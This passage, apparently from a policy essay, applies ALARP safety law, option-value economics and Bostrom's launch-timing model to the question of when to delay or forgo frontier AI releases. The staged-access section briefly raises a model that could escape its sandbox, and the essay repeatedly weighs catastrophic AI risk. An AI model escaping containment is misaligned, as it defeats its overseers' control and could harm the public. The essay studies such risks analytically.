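The House of Lords considered whether an employer should have stopped work temporarily in *Latimer v AEC* (1953). On 31 August 1950, an exceptional rainstorm flooded a 15-acre factory in Southall. The water mixed with an oily coolant and left the floors slippery. The company put 40 men on the cleanup and spread all its sawdust, about three tons, but could not cover the whole floor. During the night shift, Latimer slipped while loading a heavy barrel onto a trolley, and the barrel crushed his ankle.

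The trial judge held that the company should have closed the factory, or at least the dangerous part of it, and awarded Latimer £550. The Court of Appeal and the House of Lords disagreed. Lord Tucker accepted that a prudent employer might have to take "such a drastic step" if the danger was grave enough, but he saw no evidence that it was, and nobody else was known to have slipped.

There was also no evidence of how much disruption closing would have caused. Lord Porter said he could not judge whether a partial closure was possible or how much work it would have held up. Lord Asquith, who had set out the test in *Edwards* four years earlier, said the disruption from a complete stoppage was a fundamental question on which nobody had given evidence.

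*Latimer* supports treating a temporary stoppage as a precaution like any other, which an employer may have to take if the risk is serious enough. It gives weaker support to a legal duty to delay an AI model, because the claimant was suing for negligence and had to prove that a reasonable employer would have closed the factory. That burden of proof helped the factory owner win. Under *Edwards*, the burden is on the duty holder, who has to prove that a precaution was not reasonably practicable. A developer that refused to delay a model could therefore lose if it had no evidence of what the delay would cost.

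### Whether ALARP assumes that the activity goes ahead

The Lords were asking about one night's work. Nobody suggested that the company should give up manufacturing or, in *Edwards*, that the National Coal Board should stop mining coal. ALARP may be a test only of how to carry on an activity safely, not of whether to carry it on at all. If so, forgoing a model does not fail the test, because the test does not apply to that decision.

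Safety regulators prefer eliminating a hazard to controlling it. The *ALARP Guidance Note* (2022) from NOPSEMA, Australia's offshore petroleum regulator, lists elimination first among its preferred measures, and ONR has the same preference. But ONR's example is replacing a flammable hydraulic fluid with a nonflammable one, which eliminates the hazard and keeps the plant running.

Dropping one set of weights and training a better-behaved successor is much like changing the fluid. The developer removes a particular hazard and stays in business, so ALARP can reasonably apply. Permanently giving up a whole level of capability is closer to closing the mine. That decision seems to depend more on what risks society will tolerate for the sake of the benefits, which a government is better placed to judge than a developer comparing its own costs with the risk.

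ALARP can also make it hard to end a delay. Operators sometimes argue that they should be allowed to remove a protection because the savings outweigh the added risk. NOPSEMA calls this "reverse ALARP" and rejects it. A developer that holds back a dangerous model, then releases it because the lost sales have grown too large, is making much the same argument.

NOPSEMA allows an operator to introduce new technology that increases some risks, as long as it keeps them as low as reasonably practicable in the new situation. The rule against reverse ALARP therefore need not be read as making every delay permanent, even though releasing a model always adds some risk. HSE's withdrawn guidance allowed companies to relax a precaution in exceptional cases, such as when new evidence showed that a substance was much less toxic than previously thought. By analogy, a developer should end a delay because its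 safeguards have improved or it has learned that the model is less dangerous, not because it is losing money. It also can't justify release by saying that it can't afford to wait, because both ONR and NOPSEMA disregard whether a company can afford a precaution.

### One delay after another

A series of short delays could lead a developer to make a sacrifice that the test would not require all at once. Four three-month delays would use up the model's whole year on sale, and so cost as much as forgoing it. In the original example, the developer did not have to forgo the model because doing so removed risk worth only £5bn. But if each of the four delays passes the test separately, the developer ends up forgoing the model anyway.

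If the developer's forecasts are right, a series of delays that each pass the test cannot add up to a permanent abandonment that fails it. The first delay reduces the expected harm from £0.5bn to £0.1bn. A second could remove at most the remaining £0.1bn, which at a factor of 10 would justify spending up to £1bn. It would cost about £2.47bn, so it fails. More generally, if each delay removes enough risk to justify its own cost, the delays together remove enough to justify their total cost.

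The trouble starts when the safeguards don't improve as expected. Suppose that after three months the risk is still 1 in 1,000, but the developer thinks another three months will cut it to 1 in 5,000. It can't recover the first £2.49bn, so it compares a £4bn benefit with a £2.47bn cost, and the second delay passes. It can make the same forecasting mistake in each of the next two quarters and end the year with nothing to sell.

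ONR expects duty holders to assess the risks of long projects as a whole. Applying this to costs as well would mean that a developer should decide at the start how long it is prepared to wait in total, and review its forecasts after every delay. In the example, a three-month delay that either works completely or does nothing needs about a 62% chance of success to pass the test. A developer might believe the first delay has that chance, but if it failed, the developer would need a good reason to be equally confident in the same plan again.

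Looking at only a short period can also make a release seem safer than it is. A developer might propose to release a model now and add the missing safeguards three months later, arguing that the public would be at risk only briefly. ONR does not generally accept a short duration as enough to justify a temporary increase in risk.

### When nobody knows the probability

The most obvious objection to these calculations is that nobody knows whether a frontier model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. HSE faces a milder version of this problem in heavy industry, where estimates of accident frequency can be wrong by a factor of ten or more. In the example, an error that large is enough to change the answer from delaying the model to forgoing it.

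HSE's checklist makes it harder to refuse a precaution on the basis of uncertain figures. If the inputs could be wrong by a factor of 3 and the duty holder has not used the most cautious values, HSE is not persuaded by a cost that exceeds the limit by less than a factor of 3. In the original example, forgoing the model costs £9.83bn against a limit of £5bn, which is less than twice the limit, so it does not convincingly fail the test. The step-by-step comparison is more robust because the extra cost of forgoing the model is more than seven times the limit, but an error of a factor of ten would overturn that result too.

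A developer can sometimes avoid estimating the risk precisely by working out the level at which the decision would change. At a factor of 10, and with £500bn of possible harm, forgoing the model passes if the risk remaining after the delay is above about 1 in 680. The developer then needs good evidence that the risk is well below 1 in 680, but doesn't need to know whether it is 1 in 5,000 or 1 in 50,000. That evidence is still hard to get, but easier than an exact figure.

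British regulators don't rely on such calculations alone. ONR describes the test as mainly qualitative, and reduces it to asking what more the duty holder could do and why it shouldn't do it. In most industries, HSE can answer by looking at established good practice, and a company can't use a cost-benefit analysis to justify doing less. Frontier AI has little established practice. But if holding a model back until it passed certain tests became normal, a developer would find it much harder to justify skipping the tests, whatever its estimate of the risk.

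Regulators also favour precaution when the risk is uncertain. NOPSEMA wants operators to replace uncertain figures with worst-case assumptions, particularly for new technology or where experts disagree, and both conditions apply to frontier AI. In more moderate guidance, since withdrawn, HSE expected duty holders to take measures that appeared reasonable when the uncertainty was large. Three months of work on known weaknesses would probably meet that standard, but it is harder to argue that permanently giving up a model would.

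Worst-case assumptions become a serious problem for the whole method if the worst case is human extinction. Valuing eight billion lives at £2.5m each puts the harm at £20,000 trillion. A finite figure avoids the problem of infinite severity raised in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, but it makes little practical difference. At a factor of 10, the developer would still have to forgo the model unless the risk remaining after the delay was below about 1 in 27 million, and no existing test of an AI model could show a risk that low.

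This is partly because the developer may count only its own £7.34bn of extra losses, not what everyone else would lose without the model. For harms on that scale, the ALARP calculation will almost always favour forgoing a model over delaying it, unless the developer can rule the harm out on other grounds.

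## When is waiting worth more than deciding now?

In the ALARP calculations, the developer used a delay to improve safeguards and then released the model as planned. A developer can also use the time to find out how dangerous the model is, and then decide whether to release it at all. If the developer expects to learn something that could change its decision, keeping the choice open has value in itself, which economists call option value.

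### From wilderness to frontier models

The idea comes from conservation economics. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop an area of wilderness when nobody yet knows how much it is worth if left alone and development would destroy it permanently. A planner who waits can still develop the land after learning that it is ordinary, but a planner who develops it can't restore it after learning that it was precious. An appraisal that compares only today's best estimates of the two uses therefore undervalues preservation. Arrow and Fisher called the missing amount quasi-option value. Claude Henry reached a similar result in the same year and called it the irreversibility effect. Both results hold even for a planner who has no aversion to risk and cares only about the average outcome.

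A company deciding whether to build a factory has much the same problem. Robert Pindyck observed in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (1990) that with most investments, the company cannot get its money back but can delay the decision. Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, had already weighed the cost of deferring a project against the value of what the company expects to learn in the meantime. A 1994 book by Pindyck and Avinash Dixit made this approach standard in investment theory.

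In its guidance on cost-benefit analysis, the OECD attributes quasi-option value to the combination of uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn. Waiting to release a frontier model therefore has option value if the release would be hard to undo, the developer can postpone it, and useful information will arrive before the developer has to choose. If the developer could easily undo the release, it might as well release the model now and correct any mistake later. If it would learn nothing by waiting, it would accept the downsides of the delay and then make the same decision.

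### A two-period example

Suppose a developer has trained a model that is safe with probability 0.9 and dangerous with probability 0.1. Releasing it is worth 100 to society if it is safe and −500 if it is dangerous, and nobody can withdraw it afterwards. The developer can release it now, forgo it, or wait one period and then choose. Waiting reduces the value of whatever happens next by 5%.

| What the developer does | Calculation | Expected value |
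|---|---|---|
| Releases now | 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 500 | 40 |
| Forgoes the model | | 0 |
| Waits for a perfect test | 0.95 × (0.9 × 100) | 85.5 |
| Waits for a test that catches half of dangerous models | 0.95 × (0.9 × 100 − 0.05 × 500) | 61.75 |
| Waits and learns nothing | 0.95 × 40 | 38 |

Waiting for a perfect test is worth more than twice as much as releasing now, because the developer keeps nearly all the benefit and can cancel the release if the test shows the model is dangerous. Waiting without learning anything is worse than releasing now. This could easily happen with a delay that ends on a fixed date, if nobody uses the time to run a test that might change the decision.

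The example also shows that the two traditions measure slightly different things. Fisher (1997) took up this question in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*. The quasi-option value of the perfect test is 47.5, the difference between waiting with the test and waiting without it. An investor would more naturally compare waiting with the best choice available today, which gives 45.5. The difference of 2 is the value lost by delaying.

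Delay may lose society more than 5% of the model's value. In the earlier commercial example, a three-month delay cost the developer about a quarter of the model's earnings if the successor arrived on time. If society also lost a quarter of the value, waiting would be worth 67.5 with the perfect test and 48.75 with the weaker one, still more than releasing now. Releasing now would be better only if the loss exceeded 55% with the perfect test or 38% with the weaker one. These calculations apply the loss to later harms as well as later benefits. If the 5% loss applies only to benefits, waiting for the weaker test is worth 60.5 instead of 61.75.

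### How good the test has to be

If the chance of danger is 0.3 instead of 0.1, releasing the model now is worth −80, so a developer that had to make a final decision today would forgo it. But waiting for a perfect test is worth 66.5, because there is still a 70% chance that the model is safe. Option value is therefore a reason not to forgo a model, as well as a reason not to release it too soon. Delaying avoids the same expected loss as forgoing the model but keeps the chance of a gain.

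Waiting for a test only helps if the test is good enough to change the decision. At a 0.3 chance of danger, a test that catches half of dangerous models is useless. If the developer released every model that passed, the expected value before any discount would be 0.7 × 100 − 0.15 × 500, or −5, so it would do better to forgo the model even after a pass. The test would have to catch more than 53% of dangerous models to be worth anything. At a 0.1 chance of danger, the developer would release the model without a test, so even a poor test can help by stopping some dangerous releases. A test that caught one dangerous model in 20 would just make up for the 5% of value lost by waiting.

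To say whether a test justifies a delay, a developer must also say how dangerous it thought the model was before the test. The more dangerous the model looks, the better the test has to be before a pass should lead to release.

False alarms also reduce the value of waiting. Suppose the test that catches half of dangerous models also fails a quarter of safe ones, and the developer scraps every model that fails. At a 0.1 chance of danger, waiting is then worth only 40.4, hardly more than releasing now. The developer would lose less by investigating a failed model than by scrapping it, and might be able to repair a dangerous one. If repair turned each dangerous model into one worth 50, waiting for the perfect test would be worth 90.25. A longer test might also make fewer mistakes but would delay release further, and Bostrom's model of when to launch superintelligent AI includes this kind of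 trade-off.

### Releases that a developer can take back

In the example, release is permanent, which is true of an open-weight model but not of one that the developer hosts. Suppose the developer releases a hosted model now, discovers any danger through use, and withdraws the model after a tenth of the harm has happened. Releasing now is then worth 90 − 5, or 85, almost as much as waiting for a perfect test and far more than waiting for a test that catches half of dangerous models. For an open-weight model with the same abilities, releasing now is still worth 40. The argument for delay is much stronger for open weights, and a company might reasonably offer a hosted version first and publish the weights later, if at all.

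However, withdrawing a model does not undo what people have already done with it. Withdrawal can limit the damage if harm builds up gradually and somebody notices, as with a new kind of fraud. It may prevent very little harm if one user has already obtained instructions for a weapon, or a thief has copied the weights. In the example, immediate release beats waiting for the weaker test only if withdrawing a hosted model prevents at least 44% of the harm. It beats waiting for the perfect test only if withdrawal prevents more than 91%.

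### Lessons that come only from use

A developer may also be unable to learn enough without releasing the model. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made this argument in a 2025 interview quoted in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026). He accepted that AI posed serious risks but believed the only way to address them properly was "to ship product and learn."

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, compares learning from use with what he calls lab learning. In his two-period theory of learning from use, the chance of discovering a harm rises with the number of people who adopt the technology. In lab learning, that chance is fixed regardless of how many people use it. The table shows how the prospect of learning changes the best level of adoption in the first period, compared with a case where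 no learning is possible.

| How people learn | If adoption is reversible | If adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| From use | Adopt more | Adopt less if the technology looks worthwhile today, and possibly more if it does not |
| In the laboratory | No change | Adopt less if the technology looks worthwhile today, and no change if it does not |

The option-value argument for delay applies in the bottom right of the table, where a technology looks worthwhile but people cannot undo its adoption and can learn about it without using it. If they can learn only from use and can reverse adoption, option value favors adopting the technology instead. For instance, suppose a technology is worth 100 per period if safe and −500 if dangerous, society can abandon it after one period, and the second period counts 5% less. Without learning, the technology is worth adopting if the chance of danger is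 below about 17%. If a period of use would reveal whether it is dangerous, that threshold rises to about 28%, because society could abandon a dangerous technology after one period and keep using a safe one.

How far this applies to a frontier model depends on the harm. Gans is mainly concerned with job losses, misinformation and threats to cybersecurity, which he regards as similar to the harms of earlier information technology. He argues that laboratories are poor at predicting how people will change their behaviour in response to AI. For example, it would be hard to measure a chatbot's effect on students' motivation without letting students use it. But society would have to suffer at least part of a catastrophic harm to discover it through use, so a developer has a much stronger reason to learn what it can about such harms from tests, even if they are less realistic.

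### Giving some people access during the wait

Staged access lets a developer learn from use without exposing everyone. Guerreiro and colleagues analyse a developer that can release an algorithm to a limited number of users in the first period, then release it fully or withdraw it in the second. They cite Anthropic's Project Glasswing as a real example. In their theory, the chance that the trial produces useful information is (*n*/*k*)<sup>α</sup>, where *n* is the number of users in the trial, *k* is the number that would guarantee useful information, and α is less than 1.

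Because α is less than 1, the first users add the most information per person. If *k* is a million and α is 0.5, a trial with 10,000 users has a 10% chance of producing information, one with 40,000 has a 20% chance, and one with 250,000 has a 50% chance. Guerreiro and colleagues find that when a full release looks too risky, it is always worth running at least a small trial, as long as setting one up has no fixed cost.

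In the two-period example, suppose an early-access trial raises the share of dangerous models that the developer catches from 50% to 80%. The value of waiting then rises from 61.75 to 76. If the trial causes 1% of the harm that a full release would, its expected harm is 0.5, which reduces the value of waiting to 75.5. The trial is worth running as long as it causes less than 28.5% of the harm of a full release. This calculation omits the benefits to early users, which would strengthen the case for the trial.

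That last condition may not hold. Guerreiro and colleagues assume that harm grows in proportion to the number of users and that the developer can withdraw the algorithm. Both assumptions make sense for harms such as political polarisation. They are much less plausible for a model that could escape its sandbox, since one copy might be enough to do most of the damage. Vetting users helps prevent misuse but does little about a fault in the model itself.

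The developer also has to use what it learns. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) applies option theory to companies deciding whether to adopt AI. A company can commit now, pay a limited amount for a pilot, or wait. If it waits, it can still choose later but learns nothing about how the technology would work in its own organisation. The pilot has value only if it improves the options the company has when it later decides. By the same reasoning, an early-access programme is just the first stage of a general release if its results could not stop that release.

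### Delays that cannot be undone

Arrow and Fisher could assume that the planner would still be able to develop the wilderness later. A developer that delays a frontier model may not be able to go ahead with it later, because it may lose its lead to a rival or lose the staff and funding it needs to finish the work.

Economists have found the same problem in climate policy. *Scientific progress and irreversibility* (Gollier, Jullien and Treich, 2000) discusses earlier work by Charles Kolstad, who pointed out that spending on pollution control can be as irreversible as pollution. If a country builds expensive equipment and then learns that the pollution was fairly harmless, it can't quickly get its money back. Once Kolstad allowed for this, the prospect of learning more could justify doing less about pollution today.

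Suppose that during the delay the developer might permanently lose the opportunity to release the model, leaving it with nothing. Waiting for the weaker test is then better than releasing now only if the chance of losing the opportunity is below 35%, and waiting for the perfect test only if it is below 53%. These limits are high because immediate release carries a one-in-ten chance of losing 500, while a lost opportunity forfeits at most the 100 that a safe model would have brought. The limits would be lower if a delay could also cause severe harm, perhaps by letting a more reckless company take the lead.

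*Pilot Early, Commit Late* cites a warning by Ron Adner and Daniel Levinthal that not every sequence of decisions is a genuine option. To have a genuine option, the decision-maker must have a credible right to act later, a limited loss if it doesn't act, and a real decision to make when the time comes. A developer that says it is keeping its options open should be able to say what it will still be free to do when the delay ends, and which test result would lead it to cancel the release.

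### How much to release while learning

When a developer can choose how many people to release a model to, expecting better information later does not always justify more caution now. Gollier, Jullien and Treich study a society that consumes a good that may turn out to be toxic. The damage depends on total consumption over two periods, and scientists learn more about the toxicity between them. Better information lets society adjust its later consumption more sensibly, so it expects to be better off and can consume more now. But better information also makes future exposure to the risk less predictable, because society will consume a lot after good news and little after bad. A prudent society prepares for that by consuming less now.

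The balance depends on two features of the function *v* that describes how much people value consumption. Absolute risk aversion, −*v*″/*v*′, measures how strongly they dislike a gamble. Absolute prudence, −*v*‴/*v*″, measures how much they save in response to an uncertain future. If the good has only two possible levels of toxicity, better information reduces consumption in the first period if and only if prudence is more than twice risk aversion. In the most common family of such functions, this requires relative risk aversion to be less than 1. According to Gollier and colleagues, published estimates of relative risk aversion range from 0.1 to 100.

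In a simulation with relative risk aversion of 0.5, the best information tested reduced early consumption from 10 to 4 if society could remove the toxic stock, and to less than 2 if it could not. With relative risk aversion of 2, better information increased early consumption when removal was possible. When removal was impossible, better information could increase or reduce early consumption.

Specialists still disagree about how much these exceptions matter. Gollier and Treich conclude that the advice to stay flexible under greater uncertainty has a weak economic basis, while *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that it holds more widely than economists generally recognise. The two-period example avoids the difficulty because it involves a single all-or-nothing release and counts only average outcomes, the conditions under which Arrow and Fisher's result is most reliable. The exceptions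 matter more when a developer decides how many people should have access, or a government decides how fast an industry should adopt AI.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, study how fast an economy should adopt a new technology. The technology makes output grow faster in every sector that adopts it, but it may eventually cause a disaster, after which some sectors cannot switch back. Each year without a disaster makes one seem less likely. They find that adoption should be gradual, starting with the least dangerous sectors, and should usually speed up once people are fairly confident that the technology is safe.

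In one illustration, the initial chance of a disaster is 20%. If one is coming, it arrives after 20 years on average, and half of the sectors using the technology will be unable to abandon it. Full adoption then takes about 40 years if the technology raises annual growth from 2% to 2.6%, and almost 60 years if it raises growth to 3.8%. The technology that raises growth more should be adopted more slowly because the damage from a disaster grows with the technology's power, and a short delay matters less when so much of the benefit lies in the future. This holds only if the damage in a sector exceeds the benefit. With smaller damages, faster growth justifies faster adoption.

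These numbers do not give a schedule for releasing frontier models. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn as time passes, however few sectors use the technology, and they acknowledge that faster adoption could be better if regulation can prevent misuse. In their illustration, three months without a disaster lowers the estimated chance of one only from 20% to 19.8%, and lowering it to about 3% takes 40 years. A developer that merely watched for bad news for a few months would have almost no reason to change its mind, so it needs tests that produce information much faster than waiting does.

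In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) combine learning from use with learning over time. They allow for harms that appear only after a technology has been in wide use for long enough, so neither a long trial with a few users nor a brief general release would reveal them. They recommend an adaptive speed limit, in which a regulator caps the scale of a technology and adjusts the cap as evidence comes in. Developers may stay below the cap without penalty. Assuming that nobody can scale the technology back down, they prove that this policy gives the best guaranteed result when the regulator does not know what the developer knows or how much risk the developer wants to take. Delaying a single model is a simple version of this policy, in which the cap stays at the current level until a test justifies raising it. The proof does not settle where the cap should be, and Koh and Sanguanmoo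 leave that to democratic debate.

### Whose decision it is

Waiting can be much better for society than releasing now, even when it is worse for the developer. Suppose the developer in the two-period example receives all of the benefit but bears only a tenth of the harm. Releasing now is worth 85 to the developer, and waiting for the test that catches half of dangerous models is worth 83.1, so it would release the model. For society, waiting is worth 61.75 and releasing now is worth 40. With a perfect test, waiting would be worth 85.5 to the developer, so it would wait, but for a gain of only 0.5.

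Acemoglu and Lensman reach the same conclusion for whole industries, which adopt new technology too quickly when they bear only part of the damage. Guerreiro and colleagues add that developers may sincerely believe their products are safer than the public thinks. Making developers pay for the harm they cause would not fully solve this, because optimistic developers expect to pay little. Guerreiro and colleagues propose that a regulator decide whether to allow immediate release or require a limited trial, and then use the trial results to approve or withdraw the product.

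A regulator needs to see test results before a delay ends. Buhai (2025), in *Real Option AI*, explains the timing of AI releases as a series of options, with frequent cheap updates that a company can easily reverse and occasional major changes that it can't. His theory predicts that companies will publish fewer performance and safety results just before a major release, then many at once when it happens. If this is right, outsiders who rely on voluntary disclosures will learn least just before the decision, so a regulator would have to require companies to share any test results while the delay is still in force.

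## How long should a delay last?

The examples so far have compared delays of a fixed length, such as three months, but a developer also has to choose the length. As long as safeguards keep improving, the developer has some reason to wait a little longer, so it needs a rule for deciding when further waiting would do more harm than good.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) derives such a rule for AI that far surpasses human abilities. He compares launching it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. A patient who waits may get a better surgeon, but may die first. Bostrom counts only the interests of people alive today (a person-affecting view), and in his basic model the best launch date is the one that gives those people the longest lives on average.

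### The timing rule

Before the launch, people die at a constant rate of *m*₀ = 1/40 a year, so they live 40 more years on average. A successful launch brings medicine that cuts the rate to *m*₁ = 1/1400, roughly that of healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries. A failed launch kills everyone at once. The chance of failure is *p*₀ today, and work on safeguards reduces it by a fraction *g* each year, the safety progress rate. The corresponding decay rate is *r* = −ln(1 − *g*), so the risk after *t* years is *p*₀e^(−*rt*).

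If the launch happens after *t* years, people alive today can expect to live for

(1 − e^(−*m*₀*t*)) / *m*₀ + e^(−*m*₀*t*) × (1 − *p*₀e^(−*rt*)) / *m*₁

The first term is the time they expect to live before the launch. The second is the chance of surviving until the launch, times the chance that it succeeds, times 1,400 years.

To find the best date, set the derivative to zero. Writing *p* for the remaining risk, this gives

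*rp* + *m*₁ = *m*₀(1 − *p*)

The left side is the gain from waiting slightly longer, which is mostly the fall in risk. The right side is the chance of dying just before a launch that would have succeeded. Solving for *p* gives the risk at which to stop waiting:

Launch threshold = (*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*)

The time it takes to get there is

Best delay = (1/*r*) ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

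If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the risk is already at or below the threshold and the best delay is zero.

Suppose safeguards cut the risk by 10% a year, so that *r* is 0.105. The threshold is then 0.0243/0.1304, or about 19%. A starting risk of 5% is already below that, so there is no reason to wait. A starting risk of 20% calls for a delay of eight months, and a starting risk of 50% calls for 9.4 years. If safeguards cut the risk by 50% a year, the threshold drops to about 3%, and a starting risk of 20% calls for a delay of 2.6 years.

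| Safety progress a year | Launch threshold | Delay at 5% starting risk | At 20% | At 50% | At 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The threshold depends on how fast safeguards improve and not on the starting risk, so a developer that recalculates every year will get the same launch date as long as progress has matched its forecast.

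### Why fast and slow progress both shorten the wait

At a starting risk of 50%, the longest delay is about 9.6 years, when safeguards improve by 7% or 8% a year. With faster progress, the risk threshold for launching is lower, but the risk falls to it sooner. With slower progress, each year of waiting removes less risk. Below about 2.3% a year, the reduction is too small to make up for the people who die in the meantime, so under the rule it is better to launch immediately, even at a 50% risk of killing everyone.

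A developer that discovers its safety research is failing may therefore have a reason to launch sooner. In the ALARP example, poor progress instead strengthened the case for forgoing the model. The conclusions differ because Bostrom assumes that each person loses more than 1,300 years of life if superintelligence is forgone, which makes even a poor chance of success worth taking.

### How precise the answer is

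The exact date often matters little. With a 50% starting risk and 10% annual progress, an immediate launch gives people 700 more years on average, and the best delay gives them 910. Waiting either five or 15 years gives about 875, so missing the best date by about five years loses only 4% of the 910. At a 20% starting risk, the eight-month delay adds about ten months to a life expectancy of 1,120 years.

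The assumed death rate matters much more. Bostrom notes that about 170,000 people die each day, or roughly 0.8% of the world's population a year, less than a third of the 2.5% in his model. Most people with 40 years left are unlikely to die in the next few, so fewer people die during a short delay than a constant rate implies. Using 0.8% for the death rate during the wait lowers the threshold from 19% to about 6% at 10% annual progress. The best delay for a 20% starting risk then rises from eight months to about 11 years, or somewhat less after accounting for the ageing of today's population.

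The best date also differs between people, and Bostrom points out that the old and the ill have more reason to hurry than the young and healthy. With a 50% starting risk and 10% annual progress, his formula gives a delay of about four months for someone with ten years left to live and almost 13 years for someone with 60. He argues that giving extra weight to the worst off would generally favour an earlier launch, since they have less to lose and often less time to wait.

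### Launching now or never

Bostrom begins with a simpler model in which the only choices are to launch now or never. Launching gives a longer life expectancy if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, where *x* is the risk of killing everyone. This is true for any risk below about 97%.

Waiting can be better than launching even when the risk is below 97%. Suppose the risk is 90% and safeguards improve by 10% a year. Launching now gives a life expectancy of 140 years, compared with 40 for never launching, but waiting 15 years gives almost 800. Launching now is the better choice in the go/no-go model only because that model leaves out the option to wait, which the timing model includes.

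The two models agree if safeguards never improve. Setting *r* to zero in the timing rule gives a risk threshold of 97%, above which the best choice is never to launch. In Bostrom's basic table, never launching is best only when the risk is 99% and there is no safety progress.

With even slight progress, the model's recommendation is a delay instead, though the delay may be so long that it is practically the same as never launching. In a version that gives less weight to the future, the recommended wait is 825 years for a 99% risk that falls by 0.1% a year. At the model's death rate, only about nine of today's eight billion people would live to see the launch.

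### Discounting and the quality of life

The basic model gives a year of life in the distant future the same weight as one today. Bostrom then discounts future years at a rate ρ, which changes the threshold to (*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + ρ + *r*). A positive ρ lengthens the wait because most of the benefit of a successful launch lies centuries away, while a failed launch would take away nearer years, which are discounted little. Discounting also lowers the risk above which never launching is best. At a discount rate of 3%, that risk is 44% if safeguards do not improve.

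If life after the launch would be much better as well as longer, discounting can have the opposite effect, because impatient people want the better life to start soon. Bostrom also allows for risk aversion. Few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining years or killed them, even though it would leave their life expectancy unchanged.

| Assumptions, with 10% annual safety progress | Delay at 20% starting risk | Delay at 50% starting risk |
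|---|---|---|
| Basic model | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 3% discount rate | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| 3% discount rate, life twice as good after launch | None | 6.7 years |
| The same, with moderate risk aversion | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |
| 3% discount rate, life ten times as good after launch | None | 4.1 years |

The results also depend on how much longer people would live. If a successful launch raised life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the go/no-go limit would fall from 97% to 33%. The timing rule's threshold would fall further, to about 6% at 10% annual progress. A 20% starting risk would then call for a delay of almost 11 years.

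### Waiting before or after the system exists

Safeguards may not improve at a steady rate. Bostrom expects a burst of progress once researchers have the real system, since they can then study it directly and use it to help with the work. He expects progress to slow again after they solve the easier problems.

In one of his scenarios, the system already exists, and safeguards cut the risk by 70% a year for the first 3.6 months, 25% for the next year, 5% a year for the five years after that, and 2% a year from then on. When he accounts for discounting, risk aversion and a better life after launch, the best delay is 3.6 months for a starting risk of 5%, 1.3 years for 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years for 80% or more.

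These delays all end when a stage ends. When progress slows, *r* falls and the launch threshold rises, so a risk that was worth reducing further during the fast stage can become worth accepting. After 1.3 years, a starting risk of 20% has fallen to about 10%, and one of 50% to about 26%.

Bostrom finds that if a system would normally take several years to build, it is often better to build it sooner and spend some of the time saved on a pause before launch. He summarises this advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth." By this reasoning, Anthropic would have learned more from a six-week delay after training its next model than from the same delay before training.

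But Bostrom chose these rates of progress to illustrate the idea and did not measure them. The argument also assumes that the system does no harm before launch, which the Hugging Face incident gives good reason to doubt.

The world could also become more dangerous during the pause, for instance if less advanced AI made biological weapons easier to produce. If the death rate doubled to 5% a year, the best delay for a 20% starting risk in this scenario would fall from 1.3 years to 6.6 months. A medical breakthrough that did not depend on launching the system would lengthen the best delay.

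### Letting test results set the date

Bostrom also considers a developer that doesn't know the starting risk and considers seven values between 1% and 99% equally likely. The developer runs a new test each time its work has cut the risk by another fifth. A system's chance of failing a test equals its current risk, so a system with a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe passes four times out of five.

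With tests, the best plan sets when to launch for each possible set of results. If the system already exists and safeguards follow the schedule above, the best fixed pause without tests is 3.9 years. Tests raise the average pause to 5.1 years, with a range from 1.4 years for systems that started at a 1% risk to 8.9 years for those that started at 99%. They also lower the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%.

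Tests can also shorten the wait. If safeguards improve by 10% a year in the five-year stage instead of 5%, testing cuts the average pause from 6.3 years to 4.2, though the average risk at launch rises slightly, from 15.4% to 16.9%. Across eight scenarios, testing improves Bostrom's overall measure of people's welfare by 0.06% to 3.6%. These gains are small partly because the tests are infrequent and weak. Testing produces them only if the people in charge act on the results, and the option value of waiting depends on the same condition.

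### Counting future generations

Bostrom reached a very different conclusion in *Astronomical Waste* (2003). He argued that if the aim is to create as many worthwhile lives as possible, reducing the risk of human extinction by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years. Galaxies last for billions of years, and 1% of a billion years is ten million. A delay of a few decades would therefore lose only a tiny fraction of the future lives that extinction would.

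The two papers are consistent because they answer different moral questions. The 2003 paper already noted that someone who cared only about existing people would have to weigh safety against the risk that those people die before the benefits arrive. The 2026 paper analyzes that tradeoff and leaves the interests of future generations to later work.

The ten-million-year figure shows how large a sacrifice a percentage point of safety would justify, but it is not a recommended delay. A 2021 model by Binder, which Bostrom cites, better indicates how long someone concerned with humanity's survival should wait. It replaces the individual death rate with the yearly risk of human extinction from other causes, which superintelligence might prevent. The launch threshold becomes *m*/(*m* + *r*), where *m* is that background risk. This is Bostrom's formula with *m*₁ set to zero.

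If the background risk is 0.1% a year and safeguards improve by 10% a year, the threshold is just under 1%. With a starting risk of 20%, the delay should then last about 29 years, compared with eight months in Bostrom's basic model. Even on this view, waiting much longer would be a mistake, because the risk from AI would be falling more slowly than other risks were accumulating.

### Longer lives or higher incomes

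Bostrom's high tolerance for risk depends on the promise of much longer lives. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (an economics working paper from 2023 that became *The AI Dilemma* in 2024), Jones considers the case where AI mainly makes people richer. He supposes that AI raises economic growth from 2% to 10% a year but carries a single, immediate risk of extinction, and calculates the highest risk worth accepting.

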